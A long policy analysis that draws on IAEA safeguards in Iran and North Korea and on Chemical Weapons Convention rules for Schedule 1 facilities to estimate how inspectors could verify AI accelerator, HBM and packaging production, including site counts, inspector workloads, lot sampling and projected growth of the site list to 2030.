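In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a nuclear plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003 and found a pilot centrifuge plant and large underground halls under construction. Iran's agreement with the IAEA at the time required design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered a plant, so Iran could argue that it did not yet have to declare the site. But Iran had also secretly tested centrifuges with uranium at a workshop in Tehran, and it was required to report those tests.

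After the visit, Iran accepted a stricter rule requiring it to declare a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. In 2007 it said it would no longer follow the rule, although the IAEA did not accept that a state could withdraw on its own. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France disclosed that the plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Western intelligence agencies had already been watching the site.

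Inspectors did not find either plant by checking the accounts of declared ones. Those accounts could have balanced, because a hidden plant with its own supply of uranium takes none from declared plants. A hidden plant can also be very small. Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges, whereas Natanz had room for about 50,000. The construction of hidden plants has been the main concern about Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

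Iraq had already exposed the same weakness. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how the country came close to developing nuclear weapons despite IAEA inspections. Governments then strengthened the system. Under an Additional Protocol, a state declares more kinds of site, and inspectors can visit suspicious places much more easily, though they still rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. The same review found no known major failure where states had accepted the protocol. That is encouraging, but any undetected plants would be missing from the record.

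Iran's 2015 nuclear deal went further and covered Iran's suppliers. According to USIP's *Problems for IAEA Monitoring in Iran*, the deal gave inspectors daily access to the enrichment plants for 15 years and put uranium mines and mills under continuous monitoring for 25. It also covered the workshops that made centrifuges. A hidden plant would have needed both uranium and centrifuges, so inspectors had several chances to notice missing supplies. For AI chips, the toolmaker reports and HBM stack counts suggested earlier would serve the same purpose.

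Inspectors can lose the ability to monitor a country even when its sites are known. The IAEA has been unable to inspect anything in North Korea since April 2009 and monitors the reported enrichment plant at Yongbyon by satellite (Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024*, 2024). In Iran, military strikes in June 2025 destroyed or disabled almost 22,000 centrifuges at three enrichment plants, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025). Inspectors then lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, and the IAEA (2026) asked Iran for a special report on it and for new design information on the damaged plants. Nearly a year after the strikes, Iran had still not accounted for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to a Reuters report relayed by Shafaq News.

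If all the missing uranium were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a weapon, so this would be enough for about ten. Inspectors could state the gap this precisely only because they had measured the stock before they lost access. The opening stock count suggested earlier for HBM would need the same care. In another report, the IAEA (2026) says its governing board wants to know the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium, and the number of centrifuges. A chip inventory would need the location, quantity, type and performance of each item, and the number of packaging machines.

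### Schedule 1 facilities

Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin and VX, as well as sulfur mustard. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to make small quantities for research, medicine and "protective purposes", such as testing gas masks and antidotes. For these purposes, a state may never hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

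The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits each state to a single small-scale facility for making Schedule 1 chemicals, with a few exceptions, according to the text published by India's National Authority CWC.

| Permitted facility | Limit | Must the state declare it? |
|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility, one per state | No vessel over 100 litres; vessels over 5 litres may hold 500 litres in total | Yes |
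| One further facility for protective purposes | 10 kilograms a year | Yes |
| Research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | More than 100 grams and up to 10 kilograms a year each | Yes |
| Research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratories | Less than 100 grams a year each | No |

The small-scale facility must also produce in batches, not in a continuous process. An inspector can check both this and the vessel sizes by looking at the equipment, even when the plant is idle. If the only limit were on annual output, the inspector would have to rely on the operator's records.

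At the end of 2024, 24 countries had a total of 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities (OPCW 2025). Inspectors visited 11 of them that year, or 39%, a rate of about one visit per facility every two and a half years on average. They visited 18% of the inspectable sites for Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some legitimate uses, and about 3% of those for Schedule 3 and other chemicals, which industry makes in large amounts.

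The OPCW's better-known figure of 97 chemical weapons production facilities covers former weapons plants, which 14 states declared. By the end of 2023, the owners had destroyed 74 of them and converted 23 to peaceful uses. The 28 Schedule 1 facilities are a separate group of permitted sites, most of which are still operating.

States must declare their plans for each Schedule 1 facility at least 90 days before the year begins. For 2026, 21 of the 24 declaring states met the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025). The other three, Finland, Serbia and Belgium, had filed by 5 November 2025, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The 24 include the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Singapore, so most governments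 that would declare AI chip plants already have officials who prepare such reports. The main exception is Taiwan, which is outside the convention.

A prompt declaration can still be false. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW later verified the destruction of everything it had declared, more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But the OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it concluded that the former government had tried to mislead it, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). After that government fell in December 2024, inspectors began visiting undeclared locations. One sample taken in August 2025 contained traces of a chemical warfare agent, and the OPCW (2026) was still testing further samples from the same location. Samples from another location contained signs of nerve agents.

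The convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site anywhere in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. No state had asked for one by October 2025, even in Syria's case. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish or hostile, and may face a demand in return. A chip agreement should let inspectors start such visits, so that no government has to make the accusation.

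### Six points of comparison

The AI hardware figures below come from the site lists in earlier sections. They count each campus once and include sites in China, but exclude test houses and interposer fabs.

| Point | Enrichment plants | Schedule 1 facilities | AI accelerator plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | About 10 under IAEA safeguards | 28 at the end of 2024 | About 35 to 40 in late 2026 |
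| Volume of output | Up to hundreds of tonnes a year per plant | At most one tonne a year per state | Millions of accelerators a year |
| Controlled share of output | All of it | All Schedule 1 output | About 90% for HBM and CoWoS, a tenth for leading-edge logic (2025) |
| Can inspectors measure the item? | Yes, by weight and enrichment | Yes, by weight and chemical analysis | They can count it, but its purpose and performance need further checks |
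| Commercial secrecy | High for centrifuge design | Mostly low, with some defence secrets | High for yields, layouts and orders |
| Building a hidden site | Difficult, but states have done it | Fairly easy at laboratory scale | Very difficult for leading-edge logic, easier for packaging |

The precedents match AI chip production most closely in the number of sites. If inspectors visited AI chip plants as often as they visit Schedule 1 facilities, they would make only about 15 visits a year. This comparison is misleading, though, because the inspectors' work also depends on how much each site ships.

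States reported 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals to the OPCW for 2023, and in 28 cases both the sender and the receiver reported the transfer. For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, 807 transfers were large enough to require a declaration, and in 567 of them, or 70%, the two countries' reports did not match. Most of these discrepancies probably come from differences in customs codes, dates or rounding. An AI chip declaration would cover nearly as few sites as Schedule 1 does, but trade in the declared items would be more like trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, because wafers, memory stacks and packages cross borders every day. Serial numbers would help because inspectors could match individual accelerators as well as totals.

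Chip plants fall into two groups according to how much of their output is controlled. HBM stacking and packaging lines resemble enrichment plants, where nearly everything on the site must be accounted for. A leading-edge logic fab is more like a large chemical works with one controlled product, and neither precedent gives much guidance on how to treat the other nine-tenths of its wafers.

The comparison with uranium is weakest on measurement. An inspector can measure a uranium sample's enrichment without asking what the owner plans to do with it, and 90% uranium-235 is as useful for a weapon today as it was in 1970. But a threshold for AI chips has to change as designs improve. Even the chemical list, which changes slowly, fell behind. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, more than a year after one was used in an attack in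 Salisbury, England. Chip designers release a new generation of accelerators about every one or two years, so the parties to a chip agreement would need a much faster way to amend definitions.

Inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles of highly enriched uranium years after an operator has cleaned the room, and the Syrian samples show that chemical agents can leave traces too. Printing an accelerator leaves no chemical trace that distinguishes it from printing a phone chip. Inspectors who arrived after a packaging line had been emptied would have to rely on machine logs, scrap and interviews.

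The Hexapartite compromise is an encouraging precedent for protecting secrets, but the secrets it protected were inside a sealed centrifuge casing. A chip company's secrets are often in the same records that inspectors need, such as HBM yields and final-test results. Covering equipment would not protect these secrets, so protection would have to come from the limits on data access suggested earlier, which are harder to enforce than an agreed route through a centrifuge hall.

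A state could run a small centrifuge plant in a tunnel, or make a dangerous quantity of nerve agent in a few rooms. A secret leading-edge logic fab would be much harder to build than Fordow, because it needs hundreds of large machines, very clean buildings and constant service from foreign suppliers. A packaging line would be easier to hide, since the very small one described earlier could fit into an ordinary industrial building and run on stockpiled dies and HBM. The most likely hidden plant is therefore a packaging line with a stockpile, and inspectors should concentrate their search on such lines.

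### Why the lists are short

There are few Schedule 1 facilities because the Chemical Weapons Convention limits their number. Without those limits, dozens of chemical and pharmaceutical companies could make the listed substances, and the equipment would not be especially expensive. The number of facilities stays small even if production becomes cheaper, because a second small-scale facility in the same country would violate the convention.

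AI chip plants are few because they cost so much and customers prefer a handful of proven suppliers. No treaty would stop TSMC from adding phases at Chiayi or CXMT from opening another HBM plant. Enrichment is a closer match, since one large plant can fuel dozens of reactors and new entrants struggle to compete. Countries with centrifuge technology have also kept the number of enrichment plants down by restricting its export since the 1970s. US controls on chipmaking tools have a similar effect on China, although they have also given it a reason to build a second supply chain.

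The parties could still borrow a rule from the chemical convention without limiting the number of plants. Making more than 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical a year outside a declared facility is a violation, whatever the maker intended. A chip agreement could likewise forbid anyone to join logic dies to HBM at an undeclared site. Inspectors who found such a line would have to prove only that it had joined them, and its owner could not argue, as Iran did over Natanz, that the duty to declare it had not yet begun.

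## How much inspection work a short list leaves

According to several proposals, states could monitor AI chip production because so few plants are involved. Scher and Thiergart call the supply chain "narrow and amenable to monitoring" and put the number of relevant fabs below 20. The draft by Scher and colleagues also relies on this concentration to track new chips, and puts the number of plants using the 5-nanometre process at only two or three. *How to Catch a GPU* counts "a handful" of fabs, packaging plants and HBM producers worldwide.

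*How to Catch a GPU* uses the small number of plants mainly to argue that states could halt production if monitoring failed. Inspectors only need to see that a plant is idle to confirm a halt, but to monitor production they must count what it makes, which can take a great deal of work even at a single site.

### Sites and companies under three scopes

The count below uses the earlier site tables. It includes every campus, in China and elsewhere, that was producing in late 2026 or due to start by the end of that year. It also includes XMC's reported HBM line in Wuhan, which the parties should list at once. It leaves out interposer fabs and the plants that inspectors would first have to check, such as TSMC's AP1 and AP2.

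| Scope | Sites | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging and HBM stacking | 20 | 12 |
| The above plus logic and DRAM fabs | 40 | 15 |
| The above plus substrates, test houses and server assemblers | At least 64 | At least 22 |

TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Micron and SK hynix run 25 of the 40 sites in the second row. The third row is a minimum because it counts each substrate, test or server firm once per place where it is known to operate. For example, Foxconn's plants in Taiwan count as one site.

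The claim of fewer than 20 fabs is true if it counts only logic campuses, of which there are 15. Including DRAM fabs brings the total to 23, and counting each of TSMC's 14 phases as a fab gives 25 for logic alone. TSMC makes its 5-nanometre family in Tainan and Phoenix, so "two or three plants" is right for that family, but Samsung's two Korean campuses have processes of the same class. "A handful" is right for the number of HBM companies, but 20 sites stack memory or package accelerators.

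### Inspector-days

The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The Arabic-language outlet elbalad.news puts the number of facilities and other locations at more than 1,400. The latest available figure for field time is from 2023, when inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days on more than 3,000 activities at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

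If those 14,000 days count each inspector separately, the average visit took just under five inspector-days and the average site took about 11 a year. According to an IAEA brochure, the agency has a core group of over 275 inspectors, so each would have spent an average of about 51 days a year in the field. They spend the rest of their time on work such as planning visits and evaluating results.

At 11 inspector-days a site, the 40 chip sites would need about 430 inspector-days a year, or the time of eight or nine inspectors. That is far too low, because the 11-day figure includes many IAEA sites that hold little nuclear material and need few visits. A more realistic estimate needs separate assumptions for each kind of site.

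For periodic visits, we assume that inspectors visit each packaging or stacking site once a month for five inspector-days, close to the IAEA's average. Logic and DRAM campuses also get monthly visits, but of ten inspector-days each because the campuses are larger. Substrate makers, test houses and server assemblers each get a visit of five inspector-days every quarter. We also assume that each inspector spends 51 days a year in the field, as at the IAEA.

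The estimate for permanent presence is based on three shifts a day all year, with four inspectors per shift at each logic or DRAM campus and two everywhere else. It also assumes that resident inspectors work 220 days a year. Under both systems, the three campuses that both make and stack DRAM (Icheon, Cheongju and Micron's in Taichung) get a separate team for each job.

| Scope | Periodic visits: inspector-days a year | Inspectors | Permanent presence: inspector-days a year | Inspectors |
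|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging and HBM stacking | 1,200 | 24 | 43,800 | 200 |
| Plus logic and DRAM fabs | 3,960 | 78 | 144,500 | 660 |
| Plus substrates, test houses and server assemblers | 4,440 | 87 | 197,100 | 900 |

Monthly visits to all 40 sites would take a little over a quarter of the IAEA's 2023 field time. Permanent presence at the same sites would take about ten times the IAEA's field time but only 2.4 times as many inspectors, because resident inspectors spend most of their working days at the plant. These results depend on the assumed team sizes, and doubling every team would double every figure in the table.

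Inspectors who visited once a month would depend on records the rest of the time. At its expected rate of 40,000 wafers a month, TSMC's AP8 packaging plant could finish about 600,000 B200-size accelerators between two visits. Keeping inspectors on site permanently is therefore most valuable at packaging and stacking sites, and less urgent at logic fabs, where each wafer takes about three months to process and the machines keep records of the work.

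Cameras and seals could replace some of the night shifts. Xinhua reports that in 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container. The parties could put two inspectors on the day shift at each of the 20 packaging and stacking sites and rely on cameras and sealed stores for the other hours. This would take 14,600 inspector-days a year. Monthly visits to the 23 logic and DRAM campuses and KYEC's three test sites would add about 2,900.

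The arrangement would need about 125 inspectors, fewer than half as many as the IAEA has. The IAEA employs almost 850 people to carry out and support its safeguards work, or about three for every inspector. At the same ratio, a chip inspectorate would have a staff of nearly 400. Substrate makers and server assemblers would keep records for inspection on request. The first year would take more work because inspectors would also have to count existing stocks and visit the uncertain sites.

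### One site can be many units of work

These estimates could be much too low because the largest campuses may need more than one team. If each of TSMC's 14 phases needed its own team, the total for the 40 sites would rise by about 30%, whether inspectors visited or stayed permanently. Doing the same at other campuses, such as SK hynix's Icheon campus with its three DRAM fabs, would raise the total further. Inspectors would also find it hard to tell what a mixed fab is making, because phone chips and accelerators share the same machines.

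The work doesn't have to grow in proportion to the fab, however, because inspectors can check a random sample of lots. If a share f of lots is misdeclared, the probability that a random sample of n lots includes no misdeclared ones is (1 − f)ⁿ. In the earlier example, operators misdeclared 1% of the 640,000 wafers of the 5-nanometre family made in a quarter, or 256 full lots out of 25,600. Inspectors who sampled about 300 lots would have a 95% chance of picking at least one misdeclared lot.

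Detecting smaller violations takes larger samples. If operators misdeclared only 0.1% of the wafers, enough for roughly 10,000 to 17,000 accelerators, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 lots a quarter to have the same chance of finding a violation. At half an hour a lot, this would take about 190 inspector-days. The monthly visits assumed above provide 450 inspector-days a quarter across the 15 logic campuses, which would be enough.

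The calculation assumes that inspectors can choose from all the lots in the fab and recognise a false label. They could select lots directly from the overhead rail system instead of from a list supplied by the operator. False labels are harder to recognise for accelerators built from small chiplets, because checking their layouts takes longer and requires people who understand chip design. Most of these people work for the companies under inspection or their rivals, so difficulty recruiting them could limit the inspectorate more than the number of sites does.

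### Chips already sold

A production declaration covers only chips made after it takes effect, not the very large stock that already exists. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips and its survey of large data centres, which identified the facilities that house 15% of them. The survey did not locate the other 17 million or so.

Governments could find more than the 15%. Epoch AI used public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images, and looked only for large facilities. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and a government could order those companies to say where the chips are. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million have other owners, some of them small companies and some unknown.

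Even if only 1% of the 3.4 million chips were hidden, that would be about 34,000 chips, enough for some 2,100 clusters of 16. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites should reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but perhaps not smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips through the supply chain, partly because secret data centres are hard to find and developers can increasingly train one model across many sites. Tracking works much better for a chip that inspectors have followed since it left the factory than for one sold three years ago.

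The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore treats existing chips as a separate task for intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. These agencies would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The table of inspector-days does not include this work.

Declarations would still make the search easier. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if no new chips can reach hidden facilities, the parties need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. New chips would also soon outnumber the old stock. If TSMC used all the CoWoS wafers that investors expect it to process in 2026 for B200-size accelerators, it would make almost 20 million, about as many chips as Epoch AI counted in the entire existing stock. Actual output will be lower because TSMC also uses CoWoS for network switches and other chips. Each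 year without declarations still adds millions of chips to the stock that agencies must later find, which is a reason to start early.

### Undeclared plants

Inspectors could count every declared accelerator correctly and still miss an undeclared plant. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that a covert fab could not make frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex to build in secret, and that this will probably remain true for some years. The argument seems right for leading-edge logic. The paper also acknowledges that secret fabs would become feasible if breaking an agreement took much less computing power, since simpler plants might then be sufficient.

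The argument does not extend to packaging, because the line described earlier, which handles 220 wafers a month, could fit into an ordinary building. The IAEA uses satellite images to check declarations, but they would show little about such a line.

The owner of a hidden packaging line would still need to get logic dies and memory from elsewhere. To finish 40,000 B200-size accelerators a year, the line would use about 84,000 working logic dies and 337,000 HBM stacks. At 39 good dies per wafer, the logic would take only about 2,200 wafers, or 86 full lots, which a fab might be able to hide among the wafers it reports as scrap. The memory would be harder to obtain. If inspectors tolerated a discrepancy of 0.1% of the worldwide HBM market in 2025, the unexplained memory would be enough for about 12,000 B200s, less than a third of what the line would need.

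Inspectors can therefore guard against hidden packaging lines better by accounting for HBM than by searching for buildings, provided that they have counted the existing stock. Epoch AI believes Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, which could have supplied such a line for about 20 years. Huawei has probably used many of them since, but nobody outside China knows exactly how many are left. Accounting for HBM also doesn't help with accelerators that don't use it.

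### When an essential plant refuses

Even a few missing entries can leave a serious gap in a short list. In June 2026 the IAEA still could not inspect the Iranian plants damaged a year earlier, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). Those plants are only a few of more than 1,400 sites, but they held a large stock of highly enriched uranium.

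One government's refusal could do as much damage to a chip agreement. Fab 18 in Taiwan makes almost all of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, and South Korea's plants make most of the world's HBM. The 40 sites are in China, Ireland, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, so any of seven governments could leave a gap in the agreement by refusing.

Inspectors could still learn something from the other stages. If TSMC refused them entry to its AP8 plant, they could use deliveries of dies, interposers and HBM to calculate that the plant had started about 7.7 million B200-size packages in a year. But if they knew only that between 95 and 99% of those packages worked, their estimate of finished accelerators would have a range of about 300,000, so they could not rule out a very large diversion.

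Concentration also gives the other parties leverage, because they control suppliers and customers that an essential plant depends on. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes halting production in response, but it covers only technical feasibility and explicitly leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. A halt at Fab 18 would also stop the supply of phone and PC processors to the countries that ordered the halt, so the government responsible for the plant might reasonably doubt that they would go through with it.

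A narrower penalty would be more credible. Member states could forbid their packaging plants to accept accelerator dies from a fab that refused inspection, and forbid their memory companies to ship HBM to a packaging plant that refused it. This would stop accelerator production without stopping phone production. It would work best against a company that does only one stage, such as SK hynix or Amkor. TSMC makes the logic dies and packages them itself, so the memory companies would have to apply the pressure, and they would lose their largest outlet for HBM by doing so.

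## Whether production will stay in a few sites

The count of 40 sites is for late 2026. At that time TSMC alone had "nearly 20 fabs" in progress worldwide, including packaging plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. How much this construction lengthens the list depends on whether the list counts companies, sites or countries, because each number can change without the others.

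### Companies, sites and countries

The number of companies determines how many head offices and record systems inspectors have to deal with, but most of their workload depends on the number of sites. The number of countries shows how many governments must agree and how much damage one refusal could do.

TSMC's expansion in Arizona spreads production across countries without adding a company or a campus. In July 2026, TSMC raised its planned US investment by $100 billion to $265 billion, for a total of 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to NIST. The Phoenix campus is already on the list, and TSMC bought about 900 more acres there in January, so one entry could cover most or all of the 12 plants.

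Economists often measure concentration by an "effective number", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its 2-nanometre and newer capacity would eventually be in Arizona, with nearly all the rest in Taiwan. If TSMC were the only maker of such chips, the effective number of companies would stay at 1, but the effective number of countries would rise from 1 to 1/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 1.7. This would help the agreement, because a refusal by Taiwan would hide about 70% of that capacity from inspectors instead of all of it.

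### What keeps production concentrated

The main barrier to new producers is cost. Tom's Hardware estimates that a 2-nanometre-class production unit for about 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, 70 to 80% of it on advanced processes. A newcomer would have to spend at least half of TSMC's annual budget for advanced processes before selling its first wafer.

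Time is another barrier. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that it takes more than five years to develop a leading-edge process, build the capacity and reach high volume. For A14, the company's next process, he put the figure at five to seven years. Wei has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but his competitors' delays suggest that he is broadly right.

All leading-edge fabs outside China also depend on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from one supplier, the Dutch company ASML, and this dependence limits how fast the whole industry can grow. It protects TSMC less, because Samsung and Intel buy the machines too. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028 and asked whether competitors might take more of the machines.

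TSMC also expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. It would probably build more of its new capacity in Taiwan if not for political pressure and the wishes of its American customers.

### What spreads it

Governments are paying companies to build elsewhere. By January 2025, the United States had awarded $30.7 billion to 40 commercial chip projects, about 59% of it for leading-edge logic, according to the Congressional Research Service. A separate tax credit covers 35% of qualifying investment, but only if construction begins before 31 December 2026. TSMC planned to break ground on its fifth Arizona phase on 4 December, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026). That date is weak evidence of when the fab will produce chips, because the tax credit gives TSMC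 a reason to start construction before the deadline. In July, TSMC declined to give a firm schedule for its additional $100 billion investment.

Tariffs push in the same direction. Under the trade deal described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*, a Taiwanese company building chip capacity in the United States could import up to 2.5 times that capacity free of certain future duties during construction, and 1.5 times once the project is complete. A company adding capacity for 10,000 wafers a month could import 25,000 a month free of those duties while building and 15,000 afterward. The larger allowance gives companies a reason to always have another fab under construction, and perhaps to overstate its planned size.

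Shortages send some customers to other suppliers. SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two more years, according to The Decoder. The effect is strongest in packaging. Wei said in July that a shortage of packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's EMIB-T because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. Packaging will therefore probably spread to more companies sooner than leading-edge logic, although Wei said in October that he did not intend to "leave food on the table for others", as quoted in 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

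TSMC is also expanding in response to the shortage. It normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it is making an exception for its 3-nanometre process, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). High demand can therefore strengthen the largest supplier as well as its competitors.

Competitors' confirmed AI orders are still small. Samsung's contract to make Tesla's AI6, signed in July 2025, is worth $16.5 billion and runs to the end of 2033. That averages about $2 billion a year, which TSMC earned in about four days in the third quarter of 2026. Intel agreed with Nvidia in September 2025 to make Intel processors for Nvidia's AI systems. These work alongside Nvidia's accelerators, so the agreement isn't evidence that Nvidia will move its accelerator dies to Intel.

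Rapidus, a Japanese start-up with government backing, is the only new company outside China close to volume production. It began running a 2-nanometre pilot line in Chitose, Hokkaido, in 2025 and planned volume production for 2027. The rule for development fabs suggested earlier would already put the pilot line on the list. Rapidus has yet to show that it can make large numbers of working chips at a competitive price.

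The same three companies own the new memory plants outside China. Micron plans to invest $200 billion in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Semiconductor Industry*, and SK hynix is building in South Korea and Indiana. New companies are entering chip production mainly because China is trying to supply itself. They include CXMT and XMC in memory, and several fabs linked to Huawei.

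### The list in 2030

Twelve new campuses have an announced or implied start date between 2027 and 2030. The table leaves out expansions of listed campuses, such as those at Phoenix and Cheongju. Information about the American delays comes mostly from the Congressional Research Service, and most of the other information comes from company or government announcements.

| New campus | Work | Announced start | Has it slipped before? | Included in |
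|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus Chitose, Japan | Logic | 2027 | No known delay | Both cases |
| SK hynix Yongin, South Korea | DRAM | First cleanroom in early 2027 | Yes, construction began about three years late | Both cases |
| Micron Boise, Idaho | DRAM | Mid-2027 | Yes, first cleanroom was due in 2025 | Both cases |
| Micron Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM, in a fab bought from another chipmaker | Second half of 2027 | No known delay | Both cases |
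| CXMT Shanghai, DRAM fab | DRAM and HBM | 2027 | Not known | Both cases |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan | 3-nanometre logic | 2028 | Yes, from 2027 | High case |
| TSMC Fab 25, Taichung | A14 logic | 2028, from the schedule for A14 | No known delay | High case |
| SK hynix West Lafayette, Indiana | HBM stacking | Second half of 2028 | No, but the schedule is tight | High case |
| Amkor Peoria, Arizona | Packaging | 2028 | Yes, from 2027 | High case |
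| Intel Ohio | Logic | 2030 | Yes, from 2026 | High case |
| Micron Clay, New York | DRAM | Third quarter of 2030 | Yes, from 2028 | High case |
| Samsung Yongin, South Korea | Logic planned | 2030 | Not known | High case |

In the high case, every campus opens on time, and in the low case, each opens three years late. A three-year delay is pessimistic but shorter than Intel's four-year delay in Ohio. Both cases keep all existing sites.

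| | Late 2026 | 2030, low case | 2030, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Sites | 40 | 45 | 52 |
| Countries | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sites in the United States | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Sites in Taiwan | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Sites in China | 13 | 14 | 14 |

If every campus opened two years late, there would be 49 sites in 2030. The list would therefore grow by between an eighth and a third, with only one new company and no new country. Intel's packaging plant in Malaysia would add an eighth country, but it has no firm opening date.

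These totals understate the growth within each campus. TSMC's announced dates would raise its leading-edge logic phases from 14 to at least 20 in the high case, and its logic campuses from four to six. The third Arizona fab, for example, is due to receive tools in September 2027, according to Chen, and 周佳蓉's *台積電法說四大焦點* (2026) gives 2028 as its earliest start. That fab would give inspectors more wafers to check, but Phoenix would still count as one entry.

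China's total is probably too low, because several of its planned fabs have no public start date. TSMC's possible Texas campus is missing because the company has not committed to building it, and its application gives 2031 as the start of operations.

Production can also start earlier than planned. TSMC moved the expected start at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to 2027. But Wei warned in July that customers' demand forecasts, even if each is honest, can add up to more than actual demand. A fall in AI spending could therefore lead companies to cancel some of these projects, especially those for which they have not yet bought tools.

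### If dangerous systems need less computing power

The projection assumes that dangerous AI systems will still need large numbers of advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, examines what happens if they don't. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power for the same capability, so an agreement has to lower its limits to keep covering dangerous systems.

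Koopmanschap and Barten argue that chip tracking and transfer controls would still work at lower limits, because inspectors follow each chip from the factory. Control over fabs would weaken, since a simpler secret fab might then be enough. But they expect the supply chain to stay concentrated in the coming years. The projection supports that expectation more clearly for companies than for sites.

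Lowering the limit on training runs would also make existing older fabs more important, which their analysis does not address. The proposals they compare include strict limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The table shows how much H100 or V100 hardware a 100-day run at each limit would need. The V100 is an Nvidia accelerator from 2017 that TSMC made on a 12-nanometre process. The H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and the V100 about an eighth as many. The calculation assumes both run at 40% of their maximum speed and each V100 wafer yields 39 working dies.

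| Limit on one training run | H100s needed | V100s needed | 12-nanometre wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 2,300 | 60 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 23,000 | 600 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | 2.3 million | 60,000 |

A violator would need 60,000 wafers from an older fab at the highest limit, which inspectors would have a good chance of noticing, but fewer than three full lots at the lowest. Because the older chips would have slower connections between them and use more electricity, a violator would probably need more of them than this. The chips would also need HBM and advanced packaging, but 2,300 V100s use only about 9,200 small HBM stacks, far less than the unexplained memory that a 0.1% tolerance would allow.

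Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors would lose the ability to find hidden data centres before they lost control over fabs. Satellites can usually spot a facility with 10,000 H100s by its large cooling equipment, but one with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test they cite, a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. They think even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if the owner deliberately hid the facility.

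That order seems right for a newly built secret fab, which would be larger than the data centre using its chips. It is less certain for existing plants, because a declared fab could make 60 extra wafers without new building. The parties should therefore extend the production declaration to AI chips from older processes if they lower the limit on training runs. Even then, enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ would depend mostly on finding the chips in use, because counting wafers could not realistically rule out such a small diversion.

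### Keeping the list current

A company should notify inspectors of a new plant when it applies for a building permit, subsidy or tax relief, and in any case before construction begins. TSMC's Texas application shows that companies can provide useful information this early. About five years before the first chips, it gives annual budgets for buildings and equipment, the types of tools and the expected start date. It omits wafer capacity and the number of EUV machines, so a declaration would have to include both.

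Public filings would not be enough by themselves. For example, Tom's Hardware describes a $45 billion, two-fab project in Sherman, Texas, and a state document on the project does not name the company. The notice to inspectors should identify the operator, the planned process and any arrangement to make chips for someone else. The plant would then get a provisional entry, which would become a full one when its first production tools arrived.

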